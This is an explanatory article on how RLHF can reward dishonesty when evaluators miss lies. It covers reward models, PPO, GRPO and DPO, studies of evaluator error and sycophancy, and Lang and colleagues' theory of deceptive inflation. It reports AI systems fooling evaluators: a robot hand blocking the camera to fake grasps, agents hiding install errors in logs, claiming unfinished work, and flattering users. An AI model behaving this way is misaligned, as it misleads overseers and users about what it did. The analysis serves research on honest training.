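# Learning honesty from human feedback when deception goes undetected

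## How human judgements become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. People compare the system's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the original system to give answers that the second model scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it was given, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Developers trained later chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude, with versions of the same method.

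The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. The evaluator is whoever judges the answers, usually a person but sometimes another model standing in for one. An evaluator can mistakenly accept a lie, which then earns reward, or disbelieve a truth, which then loses reward. The policy's honesty after training depends a good deal on how often each mistake happens and whether the mistakes follow a pattern.

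### From a choice to a score

Suppose a shop runs an assistant whose instructions include a test record showing that a certain blender's motor overheats after ten minutes. A customer asks whether the blender can run for half an hour. The assistant could say that it can't, because the motor overheats after about ten minutes and then has to cool. Or it could say that the blender certainly can, that it's made for long jobs, and that it makes wonderful soups. The second answer is false but nicer to read. An evaluator who hasn't seen the test record has no reason to mark it down and may well pick it.

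For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors made choices like this. They ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness in the training judgements, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation.

The next step turns choices into numbers. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparison:

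> P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, converts any number into one between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated evaluators who give a truthful answer 1 point, an undetected lie 2 points and a detected lie −1. They prefer the undetected lie to the truthful answer with probability σ(2 − 1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. They still prefer a detected lie to the truthful answer about 12% of the time, because the formula makes every choice partly random.

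Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation. The developers start with the choices and look for scores that make them likely, by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. If 73 out of 100 evaluators choose the soup answer, the best fit scores it about one point above the true answer. Adding ten points to both scores would not change the fit, because it depends only on the difference between them.

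Fitting the reward model doesn't involve checking whether answers are true. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well their reward models predicted evaluators' choices, and got 72.4% accuracy for evaluators whose choices were used in training and 69.6% for evaluators left out of it. By that measure, a reward model that ranks the soup answer first is correct.

### From scores to behaviour

The last stage trains the policy to score well, with a brake. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

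> maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the question, y the answer, π the policy and π₀ a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily this change is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on the kind of answer it learned from, and because without the penalty the policy tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

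This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives the true answer about the blender 80% of the time and the soup answer 20%, and the reward model scores the soup answer one point higher. The soup answer then rises to 40% with β = 1, and to 65% with β = 0.5. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which helps only to the extent that the reference model was honest. Developers can also fix the policy's distance from the reference model and let β vary, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, because models of different sizes drift by different amounts under the same β.

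The two broad ways to carry out the training expose the policy to the evaluator's mistakes differently. In on-policy training, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better ones more likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind InstructGPT, compares each answer's score with an expected score that another network learns to estimate. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and instead compares several answers to the same question, subtracting the group's average score from each answer's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Off-policy training works from a fixed set of answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, takes pairs that evaluators have already judged and, with no separate reward model, raises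 the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. If evaluators chose an answer because they missed a lie in it, DPO directly trains the policy to favour that answer. But DPO never scores new answers, so the policy can't discover a new kind of lie during training and be rewarded for it, as it can under PPO and GRPO.

If a GRPO group contains three truthful answers that score 1 point each and an uncaught lie that scores 2, the average is 1.25. GRPO subtracts that average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the lie about +1.7 and each truthful answer about −0.6. The update then makes the truthful answers less likely, even though nobody marked them down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO usually runs with far more answers per question than PPO does, because its whole training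 signal is how each answer compares with the others in its group.

In on-policy training, the reward model scores the fresh answers without a person reading them. The human comparisons used to train the reward model may be of answers from an earlier version of the policy, as most were for InstructGPT. When Christiano and colleagues tried collecting all their comparisons at the start of training, the result on the game Pong was sometimes a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured part of what people wanted, and the policy's behaviour had changed in ways that made the missing part matter.

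### Falsehood, lie and deception

A falsehood is a statement that isn't true. A model that knows nothing about the blender and guesses wrong has made an error. A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model has in its context or represents internally as true. The soup answer is a lie because it contradicts the test record in the assistant's instructions. Deception is any behaviour that gives the evaluator a false belief, whether by a lie, an omission or concealment. An assistant that replied only that the blender has a powerful motor, and left out the overheating, would deceive without lying.

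Some researchers include intention in their definition of deception. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) leaves it out and measures how far an evaluator overestimates the result. This approach is easier to work with because researchers don't have to settle what a neural network intends.

Telling lies from errors is hard in practice. Ouyang and colleagues wanted an honest model but measured truthfulness, because testing honesty would require comparing the output with the model's "belief", which they had no way to observe. Truthfulness improved. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That is a large gain from quite ordinary evaluators, though the model had also learned from answers that the contractors wrote themselves, and the figures don't show how many of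 the remaining inventions were lies.

Later experiments avoid the problem by putting the facts in the prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues use DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each example has a user's question, a truthful reply, a deceptive reply, and a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) containing some sensitive facts that determine which reply is the lie. They also train a lie detector, a classifier that scores how likely an answer is to be a lie. It uses the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

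### Four outcomes

An evaluator or detector judging a single answer can catch a lie, miss a lie, accept a truthful answer, or treat a truthful answer as a lie or error. The detection rate, q, is the share of lies it catches, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of truthful answers it treats as lies or errors.

| Outcome | Share | Effect on training | Name in lie-detector papers | Name in noisy-verifier papers |
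|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie caught | q of lies | lie loses reward | true positive | true negative |
| Lie missed | 1 − q of lies | lie earns reward | false negative | false positive |
| Truth accepted | 1 − f of truths | truth earns reward | true negative | true positive |
| Truth punished | f of truths | truth loses reward | false positive | false negative |

The last two columns are a trap for anyone who reads both literatures. Hollinsworth and colleagues treat deception as the positive class, so a true positive is a lie that the detector flags. Verifiers are automatic checkers, such as the unit tests that run a program to see whether it works, and for them a positive is an answer that passes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, accordingly call a wrong answer that gets rewarded a false positive. A "true positive rate of 99%" in a lie-detector paper means that 99 lies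 in 100 get caught. In a verifier paper it means that 99 correct answers in 100 get through, and says nothing about how many wrong ones do. (Verifier papers also deal in wrong answers generally, lies or not, so what carries over to lying is the mathematics and not necessarily the numbers.)

Suppose an answer scores 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. Truthful answers then score 1 − f on average and lies score 1 − q, so the gap between them is q − f. This gap is Youden's index, J, which has the same value under either convention. A judge with q = 0.8 and f = 0.1 has J = 0.7, while a judge who flips a coin or rejects everything has J = 0.

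Rad and colleagues worked out how J affects GRPO when the judge's errors are random. If J is above zero, training eliminates wrong answers, though more slowly the smaller J is. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is below zero, wrong answers come to dominate. When they trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the theory predicts.

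J doesn't show how a judge's errors divide between missed lies and punished truthful answers. A judge with q = 0.99 and f = 0.29 also has J = 0.7, but misses one lie in a hundred, compared with one in five for the other judge, and punishes nearly three truthful answers in ten. Comparisons make the two errors even harder to separate, because an evaluator who prefers the soup answer may have missed the lie or disbelieved the truth, and the recorded choice is the same either way.

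J also ignores whether errors follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) calls an error random if nothing about the question or answer predicts it except whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something recognisable, such as a format or a keyword. An evaluator who occasionally clicks the wrong button makes random errors. One who believes any product claim made with enough confidence makes systematic errors, and a policy can learn to exploit them by sounding confident. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of automatic rewards and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

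Christiano and colleagues' version of the Bradley–Terry fit allows for random mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, which caps the predicted preference for either option at 95%. It has no term for mistakes that recur under recognisable conditions, and one such mistake occurred in the same project.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects while evaluators watched through a camera. The robot learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators approved.

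Google DeepMind (2020) later described the robot as an agent that learned to "fool the human evaluator". That's a fair description of the effect, since the robot gave the evaluators a false belief, though it made no statement and so told no lie. The training process explains this without assuming the robot intended it. Presumably some early clips happened to show the hand in line with the object, people preferred them, the reward model gave that view a high score, and the policy produced more of it.

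More careful evaluators might not have helped. In the paper's robot tasks, contractors compared clips one or two seconds long and were told to judge only what they saw happen. Someone who followed that rule exactly would still have approved the false grasp, because the flat image didn't show depth. The reward depended on something they couldn't see, and Lang and colleagues have since proved that when evaluators have such a partial view, hiding a failure can be the optimal policy under this kind of training. OpenAI drew thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth, which stopped that particular trick once someone had noticed it.

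## How and how often evaluators misjudge the truth

The people who approved the robot's false grasp couldn't see how far its hand was from the object. Evaluators of text can read the whole answer, but they may lack the knowledge, documents or time to check whether it's true.

Most researchers who have measured these mistakes counted missed falsehoods rather than missed lies, but their figures are still relevant to lying. An evaluator who hasn't checked whether a blender overheats will accept a false answer about it whether the assistant lied or guessed. Evaluators could miss lies even more often, since a model that knows the facts can avoid false claims that are easy to check.

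### Agreement is not accuracy

The easiest thing to measure is how often two evaluators pick the same answer. If they guessed between two answers, they would agree 50% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 72.6% agreement among the evaluators for InstructGPT and 73% among researchers on an earlier summarisation project. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that evaluators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs in a dataset with four judgements per pair.

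Some of this is a difference in taste, and some of it is people being inconsistent with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people came back after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose that each person has a settled preference, and that each choice matches it with probability p, independently of the last one. Two choices then agree when both match the preference or both miss it:

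> agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 68% gives p = 0.8, or one slip in every five choices. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and some people may have changed their minds, but it suggests that a good part of the disagreement between people is also noise.

The same formula gives the evaluators' accuracy if one answer in each pair is true and their mistakes are independent. Agreement of 72.6% would then mean that each evaluator picks the true answer 84% of the time. Often the mistakes aren't independent. If no evaluator has seen the blender's test record and each picks the soup answer 95% of the time, they agree in about 90% of cases but each is right in only 5%. Taking the majority of three judgements raises accuracy from 84% to 93% in the independent case, but lowers it from 5% to below 1% in the blender case.

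### Factual errors that go unnoticed

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, compared crowdworkers' judgements with their own. Five language models wrote article summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes under a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, or to sound cautious and unsure. Crowdworkers marked whether each text contained a factual error, and their instructions asked them to look things up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the texts themselves. These are the shares of texts with a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused the task:

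| Instruction on tone | Crowdworkers' count | Researchers' count | Most the crowdworkers can have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | about 1 in 5 |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | about 1 in 11 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | a little over half |

The last column assumes that every error the crowdworkers flagged was real, so the true share is probably lower. The researchers checked only about 60 texts in each style, so the differences among their own three figures are unreliable, and they acknowledge that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased. Neither limitation explains much of the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

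The crowdworkers nonetheless agreed well with each other about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But people who all fail to look up a claim will also agree that nothing is wrong with it, so high agreement doesn't show that their judgments were accurate.

A different group of evaluators gave the texts an overall score, which is closer to what happens in preference training. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered that score, and found that refusals lowered it the most and factual errors much less. So an evaluator may fail to penalize a falsehood because they don't notice it, or because they notice it and like the answer anyway.

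Evaluators in the same study also made the opposite mistake. As an attention check, the researchers included texts that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their low opinion of the answer affected their judgement of its truth, so evaluators can mark an accurate text as false because it is irrelevant.

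### Confident and hedged answers

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for phrases of doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") and of certainty ("I'm certain") in the preference datasets behind an open reward model. Evaluators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with a phrase of certainty. They slightly preferred plain texts to those with a phrase of certainty.

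The reward model's scores followed the same order but with far wider gaps. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, those expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged openings means that the plain one would be preferred more than 99% of the time. These fragments are unlike the reward model's training texts, so the size of the gap may differ for whole answers.

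Whether an evaluator is wrong to penalize a hedge depends on the statement being hedged, and Zhou and colleagues didn't check whether the hedged texts in the datasets were correct. When they tested nine language models on multiple-choice exam questions, answers with a phrase of certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%, so an evaluator who always prefers the unhedged answer might pick the correct one more often. But "I'm not sure" is a true statement when the model is unsure. Penalizing it punishes honesty about uncertainty even if the answer is wrong, and the policy can recover the lost reward by dropping the hedge and keeping the wrong answer.

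The penalty probably does sometimes fall on accurate answers. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious texts got the lowest quality scores of any style. Crowdworkers flagged more factual errors in them than in texts with no instruction on tone, although the researchers found fewer.

When people have no other evidence, an answer's wording can determine whether they rely on it. Zhou and colleagues ran a game in which an AI helper called Marvin offered participants answers to questions about obscure capitals. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing if they said they would look it up later. In a version where Marvin was sometimes confidently wrong, participants relied on those wrong answers 73% of the time, even though they found out after every round whether the answer had been right. In another version,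 participants saw only Marvin's opening words and relied on plain ones like "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on "I'm certain", so a lie can pass as a confident answer without emphatic wording.

### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested how well people and a reward model resist a falsehood the user already believes. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that reading in the dark makes you go blind. For each, they produced a bare correction ("I don't think that's right"), a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the user.

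The reward model used in training Claude 2 scored the paragraph agreeing with the user's misconception above the bare correction 95% of the time. This may reflect how the model scores short answers as much as how it scores false ones, since a bare correction gives the user almost no information. The agreeing paragraph usually scored below an explained correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time.

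In the human test, five crowdworkers per misconception compared the explained correction with the paragraph that agreed with the misconception, for 1,330 judgements in all. They weren't allowed to check facts. Sharma and colleagues found that people tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

This test was severe because the researchers had instructed a model to deceive, sampled 4,096 paragraphs agreeing with each misconception, and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They don't describe selecting the corrections this way. Some of the "misconceptions" are also debatable. The hardest group includes the claim that an average woman who struggled with her weight founded Weight Watchers, and a crowdworker who sided with the user on that claim may have been right.

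Ordinary preference data favors answers that match the user's beliefs less strongly. Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices, in terms of 23 features. They then estimated how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors, and so, to some extent, was truthfulness. No single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

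Agreement with users is hard to interpret because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to label whether each user's claim was valid before grading how far the answers agreed with it. The datasets were HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on answers to their own messages) and Community Alignment (with evaluators in five countries). The figures are the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

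| Claims compared | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the apparent preference for agreement is therefore a preference for correct answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally prefer it. That seems right on average, but it doesn't refute the earlier finding. The estimate by Sharma and colleagues already controlled for truthfulness, at least as GPT-4 judged it, whereas the figures in the table don't control for other qualities that make an answer attractive, such as warmth or detail. Training on Chatbot Arena would also push a model strongly towards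 agreeing with users on the moral claims they got wrong.

People show a clearer preference for agreement in studies where they talk to an assistant than in studies where they compare texts. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic assistant's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

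Neither experiment shows how the preferred assistant does on questions with a right answer. Naveed and Fain (2026) measured that separately in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly press it to accept a wrong answer. It ended up right 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to agree and validate. In a second test, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. On five-point scales, they rated the version told to put accuracy first about 0.8 lower for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust than the version with no special instructions. The version told to agree and validate got much the same ratings as the one with no special instructions.

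The study suggests that a developer who trained on such ratings would select against the version that held on to true answers, whatever the participants' reasons. These participants weren't knowingly choosing falsehoods. The policy questions had no right answer, and Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed the assistant's warmth and tone as well as its willingness to disagree.

Evaluators' taste for flattery has a limit, at least when the flattery is obvious. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated answers ranging from critical to extremely sycophantic. They recognised the excessive ones, and in most conditions they found mildly affirming answers the warmest. A policy that must please evaluators like these would do better with moderate agreement than with open flattery.

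### Models as evaluators

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to judge answers, and the models are more consistent. In *TaP* (2025), which compares judgements on 300 samples, human evaluators agreed with each other just under 80% of the time and model evaluators more than 90%. But the arithmetic in the blender example also applies to models, and models that learned from similar text could easily make the same mistakes.

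Model evaluators agree more with some groups of people than with others. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4 agreed with trained experts on 64% of 209 items and with members of the public on 44%, when evaluators could also rate the answers as equal. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared conversations that a model had already scored for correctness. They saw no difference in 39 of 96 comparisons and agreed with the model in 41 of the other 57. Neither result shows who was right when people and the model disagreed.

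Evaluators do better with a narrower task. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instructed a language model to find inappropriate agreement, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on about 93% of 99 difficult examples. That's encouraging, but an evaluator that simply picks the better answer is doing a different task.

Instructions can also lead evaluators to make this mistake. When the same researchers had models turn desirable values into grading criteria, values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony could produce criteria that rewarded deferring to the user or softening a correction. The researchers had searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to do this. Criteria from randomly chosen values favored such behavior in some cases and discouraged it in others, so the problem comes from particular instructions more than from a general bias.

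### Sorting the errors by cause

Evaluators can miss lies and punish truths for different reasons. The table sorts these reasons by which mistake they cause and by whether a model could learn where that mistake will happen. Several reasons usually apply at once, so the entries are judgements about tendencies.

| Cause | Missed lies | Punished truths | Could a model predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
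| Missing information | Often | Sometimes, when the truth sounds unlikely without the evidence | Yes, if it can tell what the evaluator has seen |
| Lack of expertise | Often | Often | Largely, from the topic and its difficulty |
| Lack of time | Often | Less often | Partly, because some claims take longer to check |
| Prior false belief | When the lie fits the belief | When the truth contradicts it | Yes, if the belief is common or the user has stated it |
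| Taste for confidence | When the lie sounds sure | When the truth comes with a hedge | Yes, from the wording alone |
| Taste for agreement | When the user is wrong | When a correction is unwelcome | Often, though the direction varies between groups |
| Slips and inconsistency | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

Lack of time is the best documented of the first three causes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), evaluators misjudged more than 40% of answers to reading questions when they had three minutes for each, and 31% of computer programs when they had ten. These rates are from before the model was trained on human judgements. Effort matters even without a deadline. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels an AI system had put on tables of emissions data and were right about two-thirds of the time. When they had to supply a correction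 for every label they rejected, they accepted more wrong labels and rejected fewer right ones. So when rejecting an answer takes extra work, a larger share of evaluators' errors are missed lies.

The same study found that people who liked AI less caught more of the wrong labels. A policy usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can't predict errors that depend on the evaluator's attitude unless most evaluators share that attitude.

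The effect of evaluators' prior false beliefs is harder to isolate. In Sharma and colleagues' study, the crowdworkers who judged responses to misconceptions weren't the users who held them, which the researchers expected to make the judgements more reliable. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, and of the three datasets, theirs showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. People defending their own beliefs could explain this, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

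There is some direct evidence that a model can predict evaluators' mistakes. Sharma and colleagues ranked the misconceptions in their study by difficulty, using the probability Claude 2 gave to "true" when asked whether each one was true. That probability was below 1% for 76% of them, so Claude 2 rarely mistook them for facts. Yet crowdworkers were more likely to prefer the falsehood when the probability was higher. A policy in training would still have to learn from reward to use this ranking, but the model already had the information needed to produce it.

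## What a reward model learns when lies are missed

If a policy can predict where evaluators go wrong, the damage depends on what the reward model learns from their mistakes. Lang and colleagues analysed this mathematically for an evaluator who sees only part of what happened. They assume an idealised evaluator who gives unlimited feedback, so carelessness and a shortage of data can't explain the failures they find.

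### The value of what the evaluator sees

In their set-up, an agent takes a series of actions in an environment, such as a computer. The state sequence, s, is everything that happens. Each state has a reward, and these rewards add up to the return, G(s), which measures how good the outcome really is by the evaluator's own values. The agent sees every state, but the evaluator sees only an observation, O(s), such as a log file. Several state sequences can produce the same observation.

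From the observation, the evaluator forms a belief, B, which gives a probability to each sequence that might lie behind it. The mathematics works for any belief, sensible or not. The evaluator values what they see at the average return under that belief, and chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry formula with these averages as the scores. (The literature calls such a person Boltzmann-rational.) So this evaluator wants the right things and is wrong only about what happened. The value of a sequence s in their eyes is

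> G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′

Lang and colleagues call this the observation return function.

Standard RLHF treats the evaluator's choices as judgements of s itself. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the sigmoid and recovers the difference in scores:

> log [P(s preferred to t) / P(t preferred to s)] = G_obs(s) − G_obs(t)

If every other sequence is compared with a fixed t, the choices determine G_obs for all of them, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. More comparisons improve the estimate of G_obs, but even billions wouldn't reveal G, because the choices depend on G only through the evaluator's averages. Two sequences that produce the same log get the same score, even if they differ in G. In a comment on the blog post where Lang and colleagues announced the result, Lang agreed with a reader that someone who already knew the return on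 observations would "still be doomed".

DPO has the same problem, because it converges on a policy that is optimal for whatever scores best explain the evaluators' choices, and those scores are again G_obs.

A cleverer way of choosing wouldn't always help the evaluator either. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions. The best one, c, looks the same as b, except that it occasionally goes wrong and visibly ends up as a. Whatever rule the evaluator follows, it gives b and c the same score when c doesn't go wrong. If that score is higher than a's, the trained policy picks b over c, because b never ends up as a. If it's lower, the policy picks a, so it doesn't pick c in either case.

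### Hiding a failed installation

Suppose an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can discard any error messages by adding a few characters to a command. An error is worth −5 whether or not it is visible, and an untouched system is worth 0. An evaluator who finds the log empty can't tell whether the agent did nothing or failed and hid it. If they think there is a 20% chance of a hidden error, they value the empty log at 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × 0 = −1. Hiding an error therefore raises the agent's score from −5 to −1, although the computer is in the same state. An agent that left the system alone also gets −1 instead of 0, because its log is empty too.

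The paper's version adds a chance of success. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −5 − r, where r is the evaluator's extra dislike of concealment. The log records a success whether or not the agent suppresses errors. If the log mentions only the drivers, the evaluator believes with probability h that the agent hid a failure.

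The table works out two of the cases that Lang and colleagues tested, both with r = 1. In the "even odds" case, the installation succeeds half the time and h is 50%. In the "long odds" case, it succeeds one time in ten and h is 90%.

| Plan after the drivers | Even odds: true return | Even odds: as the evaluator sees it | Long odds: true return | Long odds: as the evaluator sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
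| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If the installation works half the time, hiding errors looks best to the evaluator. A successful installation gives a total of 11. When it fails, the evaluator sees a log that shows only the drivers and values it at 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2. The average is 4.5, which is higher than the 3.5 for logging errors openly, so RLHF selects the plan that hides them.

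How suspicious would the evaluator have to be to prevent this? A visible failure costs 5 points and a silent log costs h × (5 + r), so hiding pays whenever

> h < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1 the threshold is 83%, so an evaluator who is 80% sure that a silent log hides a failure still rewards hiding it. An evaluator who doesn't mind concealment in itself (r = 0) rewards hiding whenever they are less than certain. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents across a range of values for r and h, and the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly where the formula predicts.

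When success is unlikely, the best plan is to stop after installing the drivers. But the suspicious evaluator thinks a silent log almost certainly means a hidden failure, and values stopping at −4.4. RLHF therefore selects the open attempt, and the agent runs an installation that will probably fail, mainly because the log will show that it isn't hiding a failure. A less suspicious evaluator wouldn't lead the agent to stop either, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and a success looks much better. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, RLHF can't find the best plan, whatever the evaluator believes.

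The agent decides to suppress errors before it runs the command, so it doesn't need to know that the installation will fail. Similarly, a language model that dropped every expression of doubt from its answers would mislead evaluators about the wrong ones without having to know which they were.

### Overestimation and underestimation

Lang and colleagues measure the evaluator's mistake about a sequence in two parts:

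> Overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
>
> Underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

They write J for a policy's true return, averaged over everything the policy does, and J_obs for the same average of the return the evaluator sees. They compare the policy that RLHF selects with the policy that is truly best.

A policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better to the evaluator than the best policy does (a higher J_obs) and the evaluator also overestimates it more on average. With even odds, hiding errors has an average overestimation error of 1.5, compared with 0 for logging them.

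A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy and a lower J. With long odds, stopping has an underestimation error of 5.4 and the open attempt has none, but the attempt's true return is 3.5 points lower. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but there is no time left to plan the next steps.

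The other installation task shows how trust and suspicion can both do harm. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the log records only errors, so a successful installation leaves nothing in it. Compared with stopping after Python, a successful NumPy installation is worth 5 points and a failed one −1. A verbose log that proves success lowers the value by 1 point because the evaluator doesn't want to read it. The NumPy installation works half the time, so the best plan is to try it with the default log, which is worth 2 points on average.

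If the evaluator is 90% confident that a log that doesn't mention NumPy means NumPy is installed, the agent can stop after installing Python and receive 4.5 points for work it didn't do. If the evaluator is only 10% confident, the agent installs NumPy with the verbose log. The agent's behavior switches at 30% confidence, and RLHF doesn't select the default log above or below that threshold.

None of these agents tells a lie. They deceive by concealment or by leaving a false impression uncorrected.

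### Why one of the two must happen

Lang and colleagues' main theorem assumes the evaluator described above and deterministic observations, meaning that the same events always produce the same observation. Under these assumptions, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The proof is short. For any sequence, G_obs minus G equals E⁺ minus E⁻, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives J_obs − J = Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, where the bars mark averages. Now let π be the policy RLHF selects and π* the one that is truly best. Subtracting the equation for π* from the equation for π and rearranging gives

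> [J_obs(π) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π)] = [Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π)]

Both brackets on the left are positive, since π looks better and π* is better. So at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. If overestimation has risen, that is deceptive inflation, and if underestimation has fallen, that is overjustification. For the CUDA task with even odds, the equation reads 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 + 0. With long odds it reads 1.9 + 3.5 = 0 + 5.4. (Readers who check the published proof should know that its last step prints the inequality between the two true returns the wrong way round.)

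The equation holds for any belief, and the assumptions are needed only to show that RLHF ends up maximising J_obs. If the same events could produce different logs at random, each recorded preference rate would be an average over several logs, and taking the logarithm would no longer recover a simple difference.

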